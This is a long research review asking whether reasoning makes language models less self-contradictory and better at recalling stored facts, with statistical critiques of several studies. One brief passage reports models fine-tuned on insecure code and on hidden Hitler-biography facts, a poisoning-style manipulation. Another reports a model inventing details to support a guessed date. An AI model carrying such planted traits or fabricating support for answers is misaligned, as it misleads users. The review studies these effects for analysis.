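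With thinking on, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.0%, but the share of questions it always got right rose only from 63% to 64%. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 80.3%, and the share it always got right rose from 71% to 74%. The difference between a model's accuracy and the share it always got right comes from questions it answered correctly only some of the time. That difference grew from 7.7 to 10.0 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and stayed at 6.3 for Claude.

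Thinking also lowered scores in some categories. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics and 13.3 on negation and exceptions, while Claude lost 20 points on questions about the scope of a word. Tang suggests that the models replaced correct first answers with wrong ones as they reasoned.

The evidence for this is thin. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the reported totals of 300 responses to 100 questions imply three. Each category has five questions, so with three runs GPT-5.4's 26.7-point loss would be four responses out of 15, and its loss on negation would be two. On the questions about the scope of a word, GPT-5.4 improved by 13.3 points while Claude got worse. The overall results are more reliable, and they show a small gain in accuracy with little or no gain in stability.

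### Facts, premises and probabilities

Reasoning seems to help more when the question supplies the facts than when the model must remember them. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare every pair of items in a list, such as which of two people was born first. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no single order fits its answers. The researchers estimated the share of comparisons that would have to change for all of them to fit one order. In other tests, they gave the model the facts, such as ten relationships in a family tree, and counted errors in what it inferred.

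GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, contradicted itself less about remembered dates than the reasoning model o4-mini. Its contradiction rates on three lists were 4.2%, 13.7% and 1.1%, compared with 14.7%, 14.7% and 3.7% for o4-mini. When given the premises, o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o. Its error rate on the family tree was 2.0%, compared with 13.7% for GPT-4o. When working out positions on an imaginary map from a chain of directions, o4-mini made errors in at most about 3% of comparisons and GPT-4o in more than 70%.

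These are different models, and o4-mini may simply have stored fewer dates. DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because the company trained its reasoning model, R1, from the same base model as V3. R1 contradicted itself about dates about half as often as V3, or less. On US geography, where V3 was already almost perfectly consistent, the two models scored the same. Small models trained to imitate R1 still scored between 32% and 64% on the date lists.

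Probability judgments show a similar divide. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave models hypotheses, their initial probabilities and some evidence, and asked for updated probabilities. Without reasoning, the models couldn't do this reliably. Modern reasoning models came very close to the correct probabilities in a version of the game Twenty Questions, and their mistakes were mostly numerical. But when researchers asked for probabilities in separate conversations, the answers often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one.

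*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models on a less obvious rule, the law of total probability. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 30%, and a team's chance of winning at 40% if it rains and 60% if it doesn't. It should then put the team's overall chance at 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 54%. If it gives 70% when asked directly, that answer is 16 points higher than its other estimates imply.

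Longer reasoning did not predict smaller discrepancies. The two most coherent models wrote the least, about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. Differences between models could have many causes, so the researchers also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wordings that led to more reasoning were not detectably more or less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, none distinguishable from zero. These results concern only the length of reasoning and don't show that the models would have been just as coherent with reasoning turned off.

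### Trained and prompted reasoning

Asking a model to reason doesn't always have the same effect as training it to reason. When Gu and Chen told GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step, the share of families it got entirely right rose by only 1.4 percentage points, or five families. High reasoning effort raised it by 25.1 points. The instruction didn't change GPT-5.4's total at either effort setting.

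Arcuschin and colleagues also found fewer contradictions when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used its trained thinking mode. They told the model to think step by step both with and without that mode. They counted a pair of reversed questions as systematically contradictory if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors followed a general leaning towards "yes" or "no". This happened in 1.84% of 4,834 pairs without the thinking mode, and in 0.04%, or two pairs, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking.

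Some of that improvement came from the model declining to answer. With 1,024 tokens, it gave at least one "unknown" response to 27.1% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, it did so for only 6.5%, and the share of contradictory pairs rose to 0.25%, still about a seventh of the rate without the thinking mode.

Comparisons between thinking on and off can also understate what reasoning does, because a model may write out its reasoning even with thinking off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found this in six models. They did it least on yes/no questions, where most of them gave only an answer roughly 80–100% of the time, and more on open-ended questions. Faghih and colleagues' mathematics tests therefore probably compared long reasoning with short reasoning, which makes the fall in contradictions more impressive. Gu and Chen's ordinary prompt also left room for reasoning before the answer, which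 may partly explain why telling the models to think step by step added so little.

Trained reasoning therefore reduces contradictions, but only in some cases. The reduction is clearest when the model can work out the right answer from the question or from facts it recalls reliably, since two correct answers cannot contradict each other. When a model answers linked questions in separate conversations, it can't check one answer against the other as it reasons. If it also can't work out the right answers, as with an obscure fact, reasoning does little to make its answers consistent.

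## Can contradictions fall for reasons that say nothing about knowledge?

Even when reasoning clearly reduces a model's contradictions, the reduction may not be evidence about what the model had stored. Contradictions also become rarer when a model gets more answers right for any reason, gives noncommittal answers, or interprets an unclear question the same way each time. A researcher has to rule these out before treating the reduction as evidence for either account.

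### Accuracy

Suppose a model answers each of the two river questions independently and is right with probability *a*. Two right answers are compatible, and so are two wrong answers, which both imply that the Rhine is longer. The answers contradict each other only when exactly one is right, which has probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, contradictions fall from 32% to 9.5%. The fall is the same whether the model recalled more facts, worked out more answers or guessed better.

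Vision researchers had the same problem. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) examined whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. Two observers with high accuracy will agree about most pictures even if they have nothing else in common. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time. They would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy.

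Both studies correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above the chance level by the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose thinking raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 95% and the agreement between its answers from 84% to 95.25%. Contradictions fall from 16% to 4.75%, but kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, stays at 0.5, so by that measure the model is no more consistent than before.

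Errors are rarely independent when a model answers the same question twice. A model that always gets the same 80% of questions right never contradicts itself on a repeated question, while one that has an 80% chance of getting each question right does so 32% of the time. In general, the average contradiction rate is 2*a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's average accuracy, minus twice the variance across questions of its chance of being right. Thinking can therefore reduce contradictions without raising accuracy, if it makes the model's answers to some questions always right and its answers to others always wrong.

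Contradictions also become rarer as accuracy drops further below one half, because 2*a*(1 − *a*) is largest when *a* is one half. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared models on paraphrased test questions. The more accurate models were more consistent among those with more than 15 billion parameters (correlation 0.79) but less consistent among smaller ones (correlation −0.51).

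Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, measured how much of a gain in consistency could be due to higher accuracy. They asked language models for the same facts in up to 13 languages and had another model judge whether each pair of answers matched. They sorted the pairs by whether both answers, one or neither was correct, and calculated how often the answers in each group matched when the models answered directly. They then applied those rates to the mix of pairs that the models produced after reasoning, to calculate the consistency expected from accuracy alone.

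Reasoning in the language of the question raised consistency from 49.8% to 58.5%. Accuracy alone predicted a rise to 56.8%, about four fifths of the gain. Even the other 1.7 points are weak evidence of knowledge. Correct answers to a factual question agree with each other and conflict with incorrect ones, so if the automatic judging was accurate, the extra consistency must have come from pairs of matching wrong answers. That would fit Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike.

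Combining answers from reasoning in many languages raised consistency to 74.1%, 6 points higher than expected from accuracy. But the method used the same set of languages regardless of the question's language, so its answers would tend to match across languages whether or not they were correct.

### Hedging, ambiguity and indifference

A model that answers "it depends" to every question never contradicts itself. If a model instead starts declining to answer a random 30% of questions, only 49% of question pairs still get two definite answers, so contradictions fall by about half even though the definite answers are no more reliable than before.

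Researchers can correct for random hedging by counting contradictions only among pairs of definite answers. But a model may decline mostly on hard questions, so the remaining questions are easier. A fair comparison would then use only the questions the model answers both with thinking on and with thinking off.

Ambiguous questions produce disagreements that aren't contradictions. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model to name the prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers name Robert Borden, who held the office until July, and others name Arthur Meighen, who took over then. Both are right, depending on what "in 1920" means. If thinking led the model to read the phrase as "at the start of 1920" every time, the disagreement would disappear, but the model would know no more about Canadian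 history.

Nan and colleagues tested whether clearer wording reduces such disagreement. They sampled ten answers per question from two older models and had another model attribute the disagreement to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. On a set containing many ambiguous questions, clarifying the questions reduced the spread of GPT-3.5's answers by 42% where the label was ambiguity and by 30% where it was missing knowledge. The second reduction suggests that either the labels were often wrong or the added detail helped the model find the answer.

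A model may also have no reason to prefer one acceptable answer over another. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that names the Royalists once and the Parliamentarians the next time has made no mistake. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. Each set has one question with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers and one that is too vague to answer.

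They then tested how well agreement between samples identified good responses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Across five models, the score averaged 0.51 on questions with a single answer and 0.39 on questions with several. It averaged 0.36 on a mixture of single-answer and vague questions, where the right response to the vague ones was to ask for clarification.

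Forced choices can make indifference look like contradiction. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments in which models had to choose between saving people from different countries. A model with no preference still had to name a country. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. If an indifferent model adopted a tie-breaking rule in its chain of thought, such as alphabetical order, its choices would become perfectly consistent even though it still had no preference.

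### Bias and variance in "The Hot Mess of AI"

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail mainly by repeating the same mistake or by behaving erratically. They split error into bias, the part that recurs in every sample, and variance, the part that changes from sample to sample.

The split is easiest to see for a yes/no question that the model gets right with probability *p*. If (1, 0) stands for a right answer and (0, 1) for a wrong one, the total error is the average squared distance between the samples and the right answer, which is 2(1 − *p*). The squared bias is the squared distance between the average of the samples, (*p*, 1 − *p*), and the right answer, which is 2(1 − *p*)². The variance is the remainder, 2*p*(1 − *p*), and it equals the probability that two samples contradict each other.

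The study's main measure is error-incoherence, which is variance as a share of total error across a set of questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

For a single yes/no question, this squared-distance version of error-incoherence simplifies to *p*. If a model improves from 80% to 95% accuracy on every question, its error-incoherence therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.95, while its contradictions fall from 32% to 9.5%. Hägele and colleagues stress in their summary of the work that they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur. One of the researchers later suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure, in the comments on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

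The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also split the samples for each graduate-level science question at their median length. The longer samples had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. However, larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

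Both findings can hold because one compares samples at the same budget and the other compares budgets. At a fixed budget, some samples may run longer because the model got into difficulty and had to try another approach. A larger budget gives every sample more room to catch mistakes. With invented numbers, raising the budget could lower error-incoherence from 0.40 to 0.35 in the shorter half of the samples at each budget, and from 0.60 to 0.55 in the longer half. The longer samples would be worse at both budgets, even though the larger budget helped.

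Hägele and colleagues also suspect that larger budgets help by letting the model backtrack and correct errors, but their evidence is weak. They counted how often Qwen3's chains of thought contained the word "Wait", a rough sign that the model is checking its work. More frequent use of the word was associated with higher error-incoherence on general-knowledge questions and had no clear relation to it on science questions.

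*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the gap between longer and shorter samples. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can support more. The extra variation would then come from the questions, not the models. Either way, the gap does not show that longer reasoning causes contradictions.

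Averaging a model's answers can make them steadier without changing its knowledge. Hägele and colleagues sampled o4-mini 320 times on each science question and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options, in groups of up to 32 samples. Averaging *E* samples cut the variance to about 1/*E* of its original size and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts.

### The objection from Graham and colleagues

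Graham and colleagues argue that error-incoherence makes accurate models look incoherent. They invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the code from *The Hot Mess of AI*. The main version of the measure uses logarithms of probabilities. The table gives their scores, the scores from the squared-distance version, and the chance that two answers differ if a model gives each option with the frequency shown.

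| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, main version | Error-incoherence, squared version | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A model that is right 8 times in 9 is as likely to contradict itself as one that gives the same wrong answer 8 times in 9, but the first gets the maximum score and the second gets 0.125. The accurate model even scores higher than one that spreads its answers evenly over the three options.

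The main version is so extreme because it averages the logarithms of probabilities, and the code assigns a probability of about one in a trillion to any option other than the sampled answer. This puts nearly all the weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias almost vanishes and nearly all the error counts as variance. The squared version is less extreme but ranks the four cases in the same order.

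The score of 1.000 is correct under Hägele and colleagues' definition, because when a model usually gets a question right, each of its errors departs from its usual answer. But a higher score does not necessarily mean that the model contradicts itself more.

The same property could explain why error-incoherence tended to rise with model size on the hardest questions in two of the three model families they tested. Graham and colleagues show that the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each, and is always wrong on four and wrong once on each of the other six. It scores 6/46, or 0.13. A larger model that is wrong only once on each of three questions scores 3/3, or 1, although its answers vary half as often.

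Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data: the spread of the answers, how often two samples disagreed, how often a sample differed from the most common answer, and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The larger models contradicted themselves less, but they were also more accurate, which could account for much of the fall.

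For their own test, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions meant to exclude ambiguity and indifference. Each has either high stakes or a clear-cut answer. One comes from someone who has had four beers and wants to drive home. The researchers sampled each model 20 times per question and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into incompatible positions. Declining every time counted as a single position, so a model could still appear consistent by always hedging.

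The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradicted themselves. They averaged 1.06 effective positions per question, on a scale where 1 means every answer took the same position and 2 means the answers split evenly between two. Each model took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Versions of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves far more.

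Long reasoning cannot explain the standard models' consistency. Three of them, o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, ran with low reasoning effort. The other models capable of reasoning, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, ran with reasoning disabled, though they could still reason in their visible answers. The experiment had no comparison with reasoning turned on, so it can't show what reasoning would have added.

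Graham and colleagues suggest that some of the inconsistency in earlier studies came from ambiguity or indifference. They also acknowledge that their questions resemble the situations that developers train models to handle, which could favour the standard models.

One of their side experiments shows how hard it is to separate consistency from ability. Adding written reasoning to the insecure-code training data made the model more consistent, but also raised its accuracy on grade-school math from 78% to 93%. Another model was trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Adding reasoning to that data also made the model more consistent, but its math accuracy stayed at 95%, so improved mathematical ability can't explain the whole effect.

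### How far a fall in contradictions should move the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one account over another. It is the probability of the result under the first account divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before seeing the result by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. The probabilities in this example are invented.

Suppose someone considers the bottleneck and construction accounts equally likely for a set of questions, then finds that the model contradicts itself less when it can think first. This result might have a probability of 0.9 under the bottleneck account. It might have a probability of 0.8 under the construction account, because a model that works out more right answers also contradicts itself less. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the result raises the probability of the bottleneck account only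 from 50% to about 53%.

Now suppose that contradictions decrease only for encoded facts, the ones that tests show the model has stored. The bottleneck account predicts this pattern, so its probability under that account might still be 0.9. Under the construction account it might be 0.4, because a model that builds its answers should often also improve on facts it hasn't stored. I allow as much as 0.4 because the model may also have stored more related material about its encoded facts, which would make them easier to work out. The ratio is now 2.25, which raises the probability of the bottleneck account from 50% to 69%.

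About seven independent results of the first kind would move the odds as far as one result of the second kind. But seven such experiments would rarely be independent, because a rise in accuracy could explain the fall in contradictions in all of them.

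## Does thinking recover facts that the model already stores?

To find out whether thinking helps mainly with encoded facts, researchers first need to know which facts a model has encoded. Calderon and colleagues devised tests for this that work even on commercial models, whose parameters and training data are secret. Their results are the strongest evidence for the bottleneck account.

### Tests for encoding and for knowledge

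Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, a standard source of training text. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia article up to the words "along with bassist" and let it continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist's name. The model responded eight times to each version. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the responses to at least one version were correct, excluding vague answers and refusals. They turned thinking off because a model that could reason might work out the name.

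To test whether the fact is known, the researchers remove the passage and ask the model four questions, again eight times each. Two ask for the bassist, once in wording close to the article's and once in everyday language. The other two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed. They count the fact as known if the model answers each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. They run this test both with thinking off and with thinking on.

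A model that knows a fact in this sense is consistent under majority voting, because the vote on each of the four questions would return the right answer. Its single answers can still contradict each other. A model that is right with probability 5/8 counts as knowing the fact, but if it answers the same question twice, one answer will be right and the other wrong 47% of the time.

Each fact falls into one of five profiles, based on the results. The table illustrates the profiles with the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. It also gives the share of facts in each profile for three of the 13 models.

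| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Passes the encoding test and answers all four questions with thinking off | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Passes the encoding test but answers all four questions only with thinking on | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Passes the encoding test but doesn't answer all four questions in either mode | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
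| Inference without encoding | Fails the encoding test but answers all four questions with thinking on | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | Fails the encoding test and doesn't answer all four questions in either mode | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. With thinking off, they could not recall 26–34% of all the facts even though they had encoded them. Thinking reduced this share to 11–12%. That figure slightly understates the failures that remain with thinking on, because it counts a fact as known if the model knew it in either mode, and thinking made the models lose some facts they had known without it.

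Among the Gemma3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models stored far more facts but could not recall many of them.

In models trained to think, thinking helped more with facts the model had encoded than with facts it had not, and this comparison matters most for the bottleneck account. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model didn't know with thinking off. For facts the model had not encoded, Calderon and colleagues report 5–20% in their text and 5–15% in a caption. The wider range looks right, since their detailed results imply 19% for GPT-5-mini.

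For the strongest models, the second percentage rests on very few facts. GPT-5 failed to encode only about 100 facts, and thinking recovered about 17 of them. The comparison is firmer for GPT-5-mini, which failed to encode about 360. Thinking recovered 52% of its unknown encoded facts and 19% of those it failed to encode.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones with thinking off. Thinking added 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones.

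The researchers take this to mean that thinking helps most where recall is weakest. But rare facts also left more room for improvement. Thinking recovered 73% of the popular facts that Gemini-3-Pro had encoded but failed to recall without thinking, and 55% of the rare ones.

The direction of the question also affected recall. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" cannot say who Bob's wife is. GPT-5 showed a mild form of this. With thinking off, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reversed questions for 74%. Thinking raised these figures by 12 and 19 points, almost closing the gap.

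With thinking off, GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of encoded facts, but it passed both questions in at least one direction for about 92%. So it was inconsistent on most of the facts it failed to "know", because it could state them in one direction but not the other. For example, a model might say that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk but name a different band when asked who played their first gig there.

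Wording made much less difference. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between the two phrasings and found no significant difference in success rates. A model could still contradict itself, though, by failing on different facts under each phrasing.

When the researchers turned the questions into multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder than the direct ones. They concluded that the models had stored the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. But a model given four bands as options can recall where each first played and choose the one that matches, which would require only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk.

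*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports on a model trained to use a chain of thought to reason about newly learned facts. To answer a reversed question, the model proposed candidate answers and checked what it remembered about each. This helped, but the model still did worse than when the facts were in its prompt.

Training also affects whether a model can recall a fact in reverse without such a search. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters on forward statements alone, and it answered almost no reversed questions. With a different mixture of training data, it answered half of them.

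Some of the reversed answers that thinking recovers may therefore be the mixed case, in which the model has stored a fact, such as that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, but finds the answer to the reversed question by searching. The direct questions give cleaner evidence of recall because they have the same answer the model produced after the Wikipedia passage. With thinking off, GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of encoded facts, and thinking recovered about 70% of those facts.

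### Recall, inference or more varied answers

Thinking could turn an unknown fact into a known one in three ways. It could make the model's answers more varied, so a correct one turns up more often by chance. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it could help the model retrieve the fact itself, whether through the extra computation or through what it writes.

For models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues reject the first explanation, that thinking only makes answers more varied. Suppose a model names the wrong venue for Oasis's first gig in all eight samples. More variety might produce the correct answer, the Boardwalk, once or twice, but not consistently. The researchers estimated how many questions each model would answer correctly in at least one of eight samples, at least two, and so on up to all eight. In six of the models trained to think, including GPT-5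 and Gemini-3-Pro, thinking raised the number at every level, which greater variety alone could not explain.

By contrast, the Gemma3 models, which had no such training, got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently when told to reason step by step. More varied answers may explain much of the benefit for these models.

Inference is harder to rule out. A model might reach an answer it hasn't stored by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there in the 1990s, and that new bands often played at it. But Calderon and colleagues concede that a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, so inference would produce part of the gap too.

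They still favour recall because each question asks for a single fact and requires no chain of deductions. This argument is convincing for Bobby Paterson's name, which would be hard to deduce from other facts, but less so for a venue or date that related facts could narrow down. A better test would compare an encoded fact with one from the same Wikipedia page that the model hadn't encoded, since the model's background knowledge would be similar for both.

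### What the encoding test can miss

The gap between encoding and knowledge partly reflects how Calderon and colleagues defined them. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests that use passages, but knows the fact only if it passes all four tests that use questions. If a model passes each of the six tests 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will encode 99% of facts but know only 66%, even though the questions are no harder than the passages. If thinking then raises its pass rate on each question by 6 points, to 96%, the share of facts it knows will rise by 19 points, to 85%.

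The same definitions could exaggerate the difference in recovery rates. The model may need to improve on only one of the four questions to recover an encoded fact, but on all four to recover a fact it hasn't encoded. Researchers could avoid both problems by comparing success on one question with and without the passage, and by matching facts on how often the model answered correctly before thinking.

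The choice of 50% as the pass mark matters less. Calderon and colleagues tried five other pass marks, including 99%, and over 10% of facts were still known only with thinking.

A model might also guess the answer from the passage, which would make a fact look encoded when it isn't. The researchers used another model to filter out facts that were easy to guess. The smallest Gemma3 model encoded only 14% of the remaining facts, so the passages alone don't reveal most of the answers. A larger model could still guess better. Testing it on similar passages about invented bands and places would show how often it guesses details that it could not have stored.

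### Training a model to recall

If thinking retrieves stored facts, training might make a model better at retrieving them without teaching it new ones. Ma and Hewitt (2026) first tested whether reasoning models already retrieve stored facts as well as they can (*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*). They gave four models trivia questions and questions that people typed into Google, with no access to outside sources. Forcing the three open models to answer without reasoning lowered their scores by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Adding "think step-by-step" to the normal prompt raised all four models' scores by an average of 0.8 points.

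The same instruction slightly lowered three models' scores on mathematics. Ma and Hewitt conclude that models don't reason as well as they can by default when recalling facts, perhaps because their training concentrates on mathematics and code. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because the instruction improved its mathematics score by 1.2 points, more than it improved either of its recall scores.

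They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on trivia questions. The reward depended on the answer and its format, not on the quality of the reasoning. The model's score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new trivia questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on the Google questions. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance. The bottleneck account predicts roughly this pattern, since training should help a model retrieve facts it has stored but not ones it lacks.

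The chains of thought became slightly longer, but the reasoning didn't look consistently better. In many cases, the trained model reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model named Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility, then answered "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" straight away. No reasoning steps came before that answer, so in cases like this the training probably improved recall or guessing.

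### When thinking makes factual answers worse

Thinking can also stop a model from recalling a fact that it recalls without thinking. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared five Qwen3 models' answers to trivia questions with thinking off and on. With the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.7% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 7.5%. For the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, the figures were 10.2% and 6.3%. The chains of thought that led from right answers to wrong ones often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure".

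Thinking may not have caused all of these changes. If the answers were sampled at random, some would also have changed between two runs with thinking off. Running the test with thinking off both times would show how many.

Other researchers have found that reasoning models hallucinate more, meaning they state more falsehoods as fact. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several such studies, including two in which reasoning models struggled to recognize unanswerable questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models on questions about things that don't exist, but letting a model reason more did not raise the rate further.

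*HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on facts supplied in the prompt. Extended thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on information it could read in the prompt from 3.7% to 1.7%, but increased its error rate on cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. These results provide little evidence about stored facts, because the model was either reading the facts or being asked about things for which there were no facts to recall.

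*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, without access to outside sources, and varied how long the models thought. Longer thinking rarely made the models more accurate and often made them hallucinate more. When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of SimpleQA questions it answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points.

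However, longer thinking had mainly made the model more willing to answer. Of its new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one chain of thought, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", inventing details to support the date.

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a set of model rankings, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, so a model can have a low rate just because it seldom attempts an answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 67% of the questions right.

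The best response to Zhao and colleagues' main result is their own comparison of the model with thinking on and off. The table shows their figures for SimpleQA. The last column, calculated from the other two, excludes questions the model declined to answer.

| Model | Correct, thinking off → on | Wrong, off → on | Correct among questions answered, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
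| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

With thinking on, GPT-5 got twice as many questions right and made fewer mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly attempted more questions, with about the same success rate. The Qwen3 models got no more questions right and made fewer mistakes mainly by declining more often, perhaps because they had stored few of the facts.

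GPT-5 achieved its gain at low effort, with an average of fewer than 500 tokens of thinking, and higher effort added little. Both results fit the bottleneck account, because once a model has recalled its stored facts in a short chain of thought, thinking longer recovers few more.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what thinking can add. Let *A* be the right answer to question *c*, *M* the trained model and *R* its final response. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

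*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M* | *c*).

Thinking longer cannot give a model's response more information about the right answer than the model already contains. So if thinking reliably improves its answers about a fact that nothing else implies, such as a stranger's birthday, the model must have stored some trace of that fact. Most real questions are less arbitrary. A model may be able to narrow down the year of an award from what it has stored about the winner's career, so some of GPT-5's improvement could still come from inference.

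## Is it the extra computation or the content of the reasoning that helps?

A chain of thought could help a model recall a fact in two ways. Each token the model writes takes another pass through the network, and this extra computation might help it retrieve the fact regardless of which words it writes. Or the words themselves might help, as when listing a person's colleagues helps someone remember that person's name. Researchers can separate the two by replacing the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length, which keeps the extra computation but removes the content.

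### Layers and written steps

At each position in the text, a layer of a transformer can use only the results of lower layers at that position and earlier ones. A model with 60 layers can therefore carry out at most 60 steps in a row before it picks its first token, however long the question is. Writing a token lets the model go past this limit, because the top layer's result goes back in at the bottom as a token and the next pass can start from it.

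Suppose a model has to determine whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. If it writes whether the count so far is odd or even after each digit, each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next digit.

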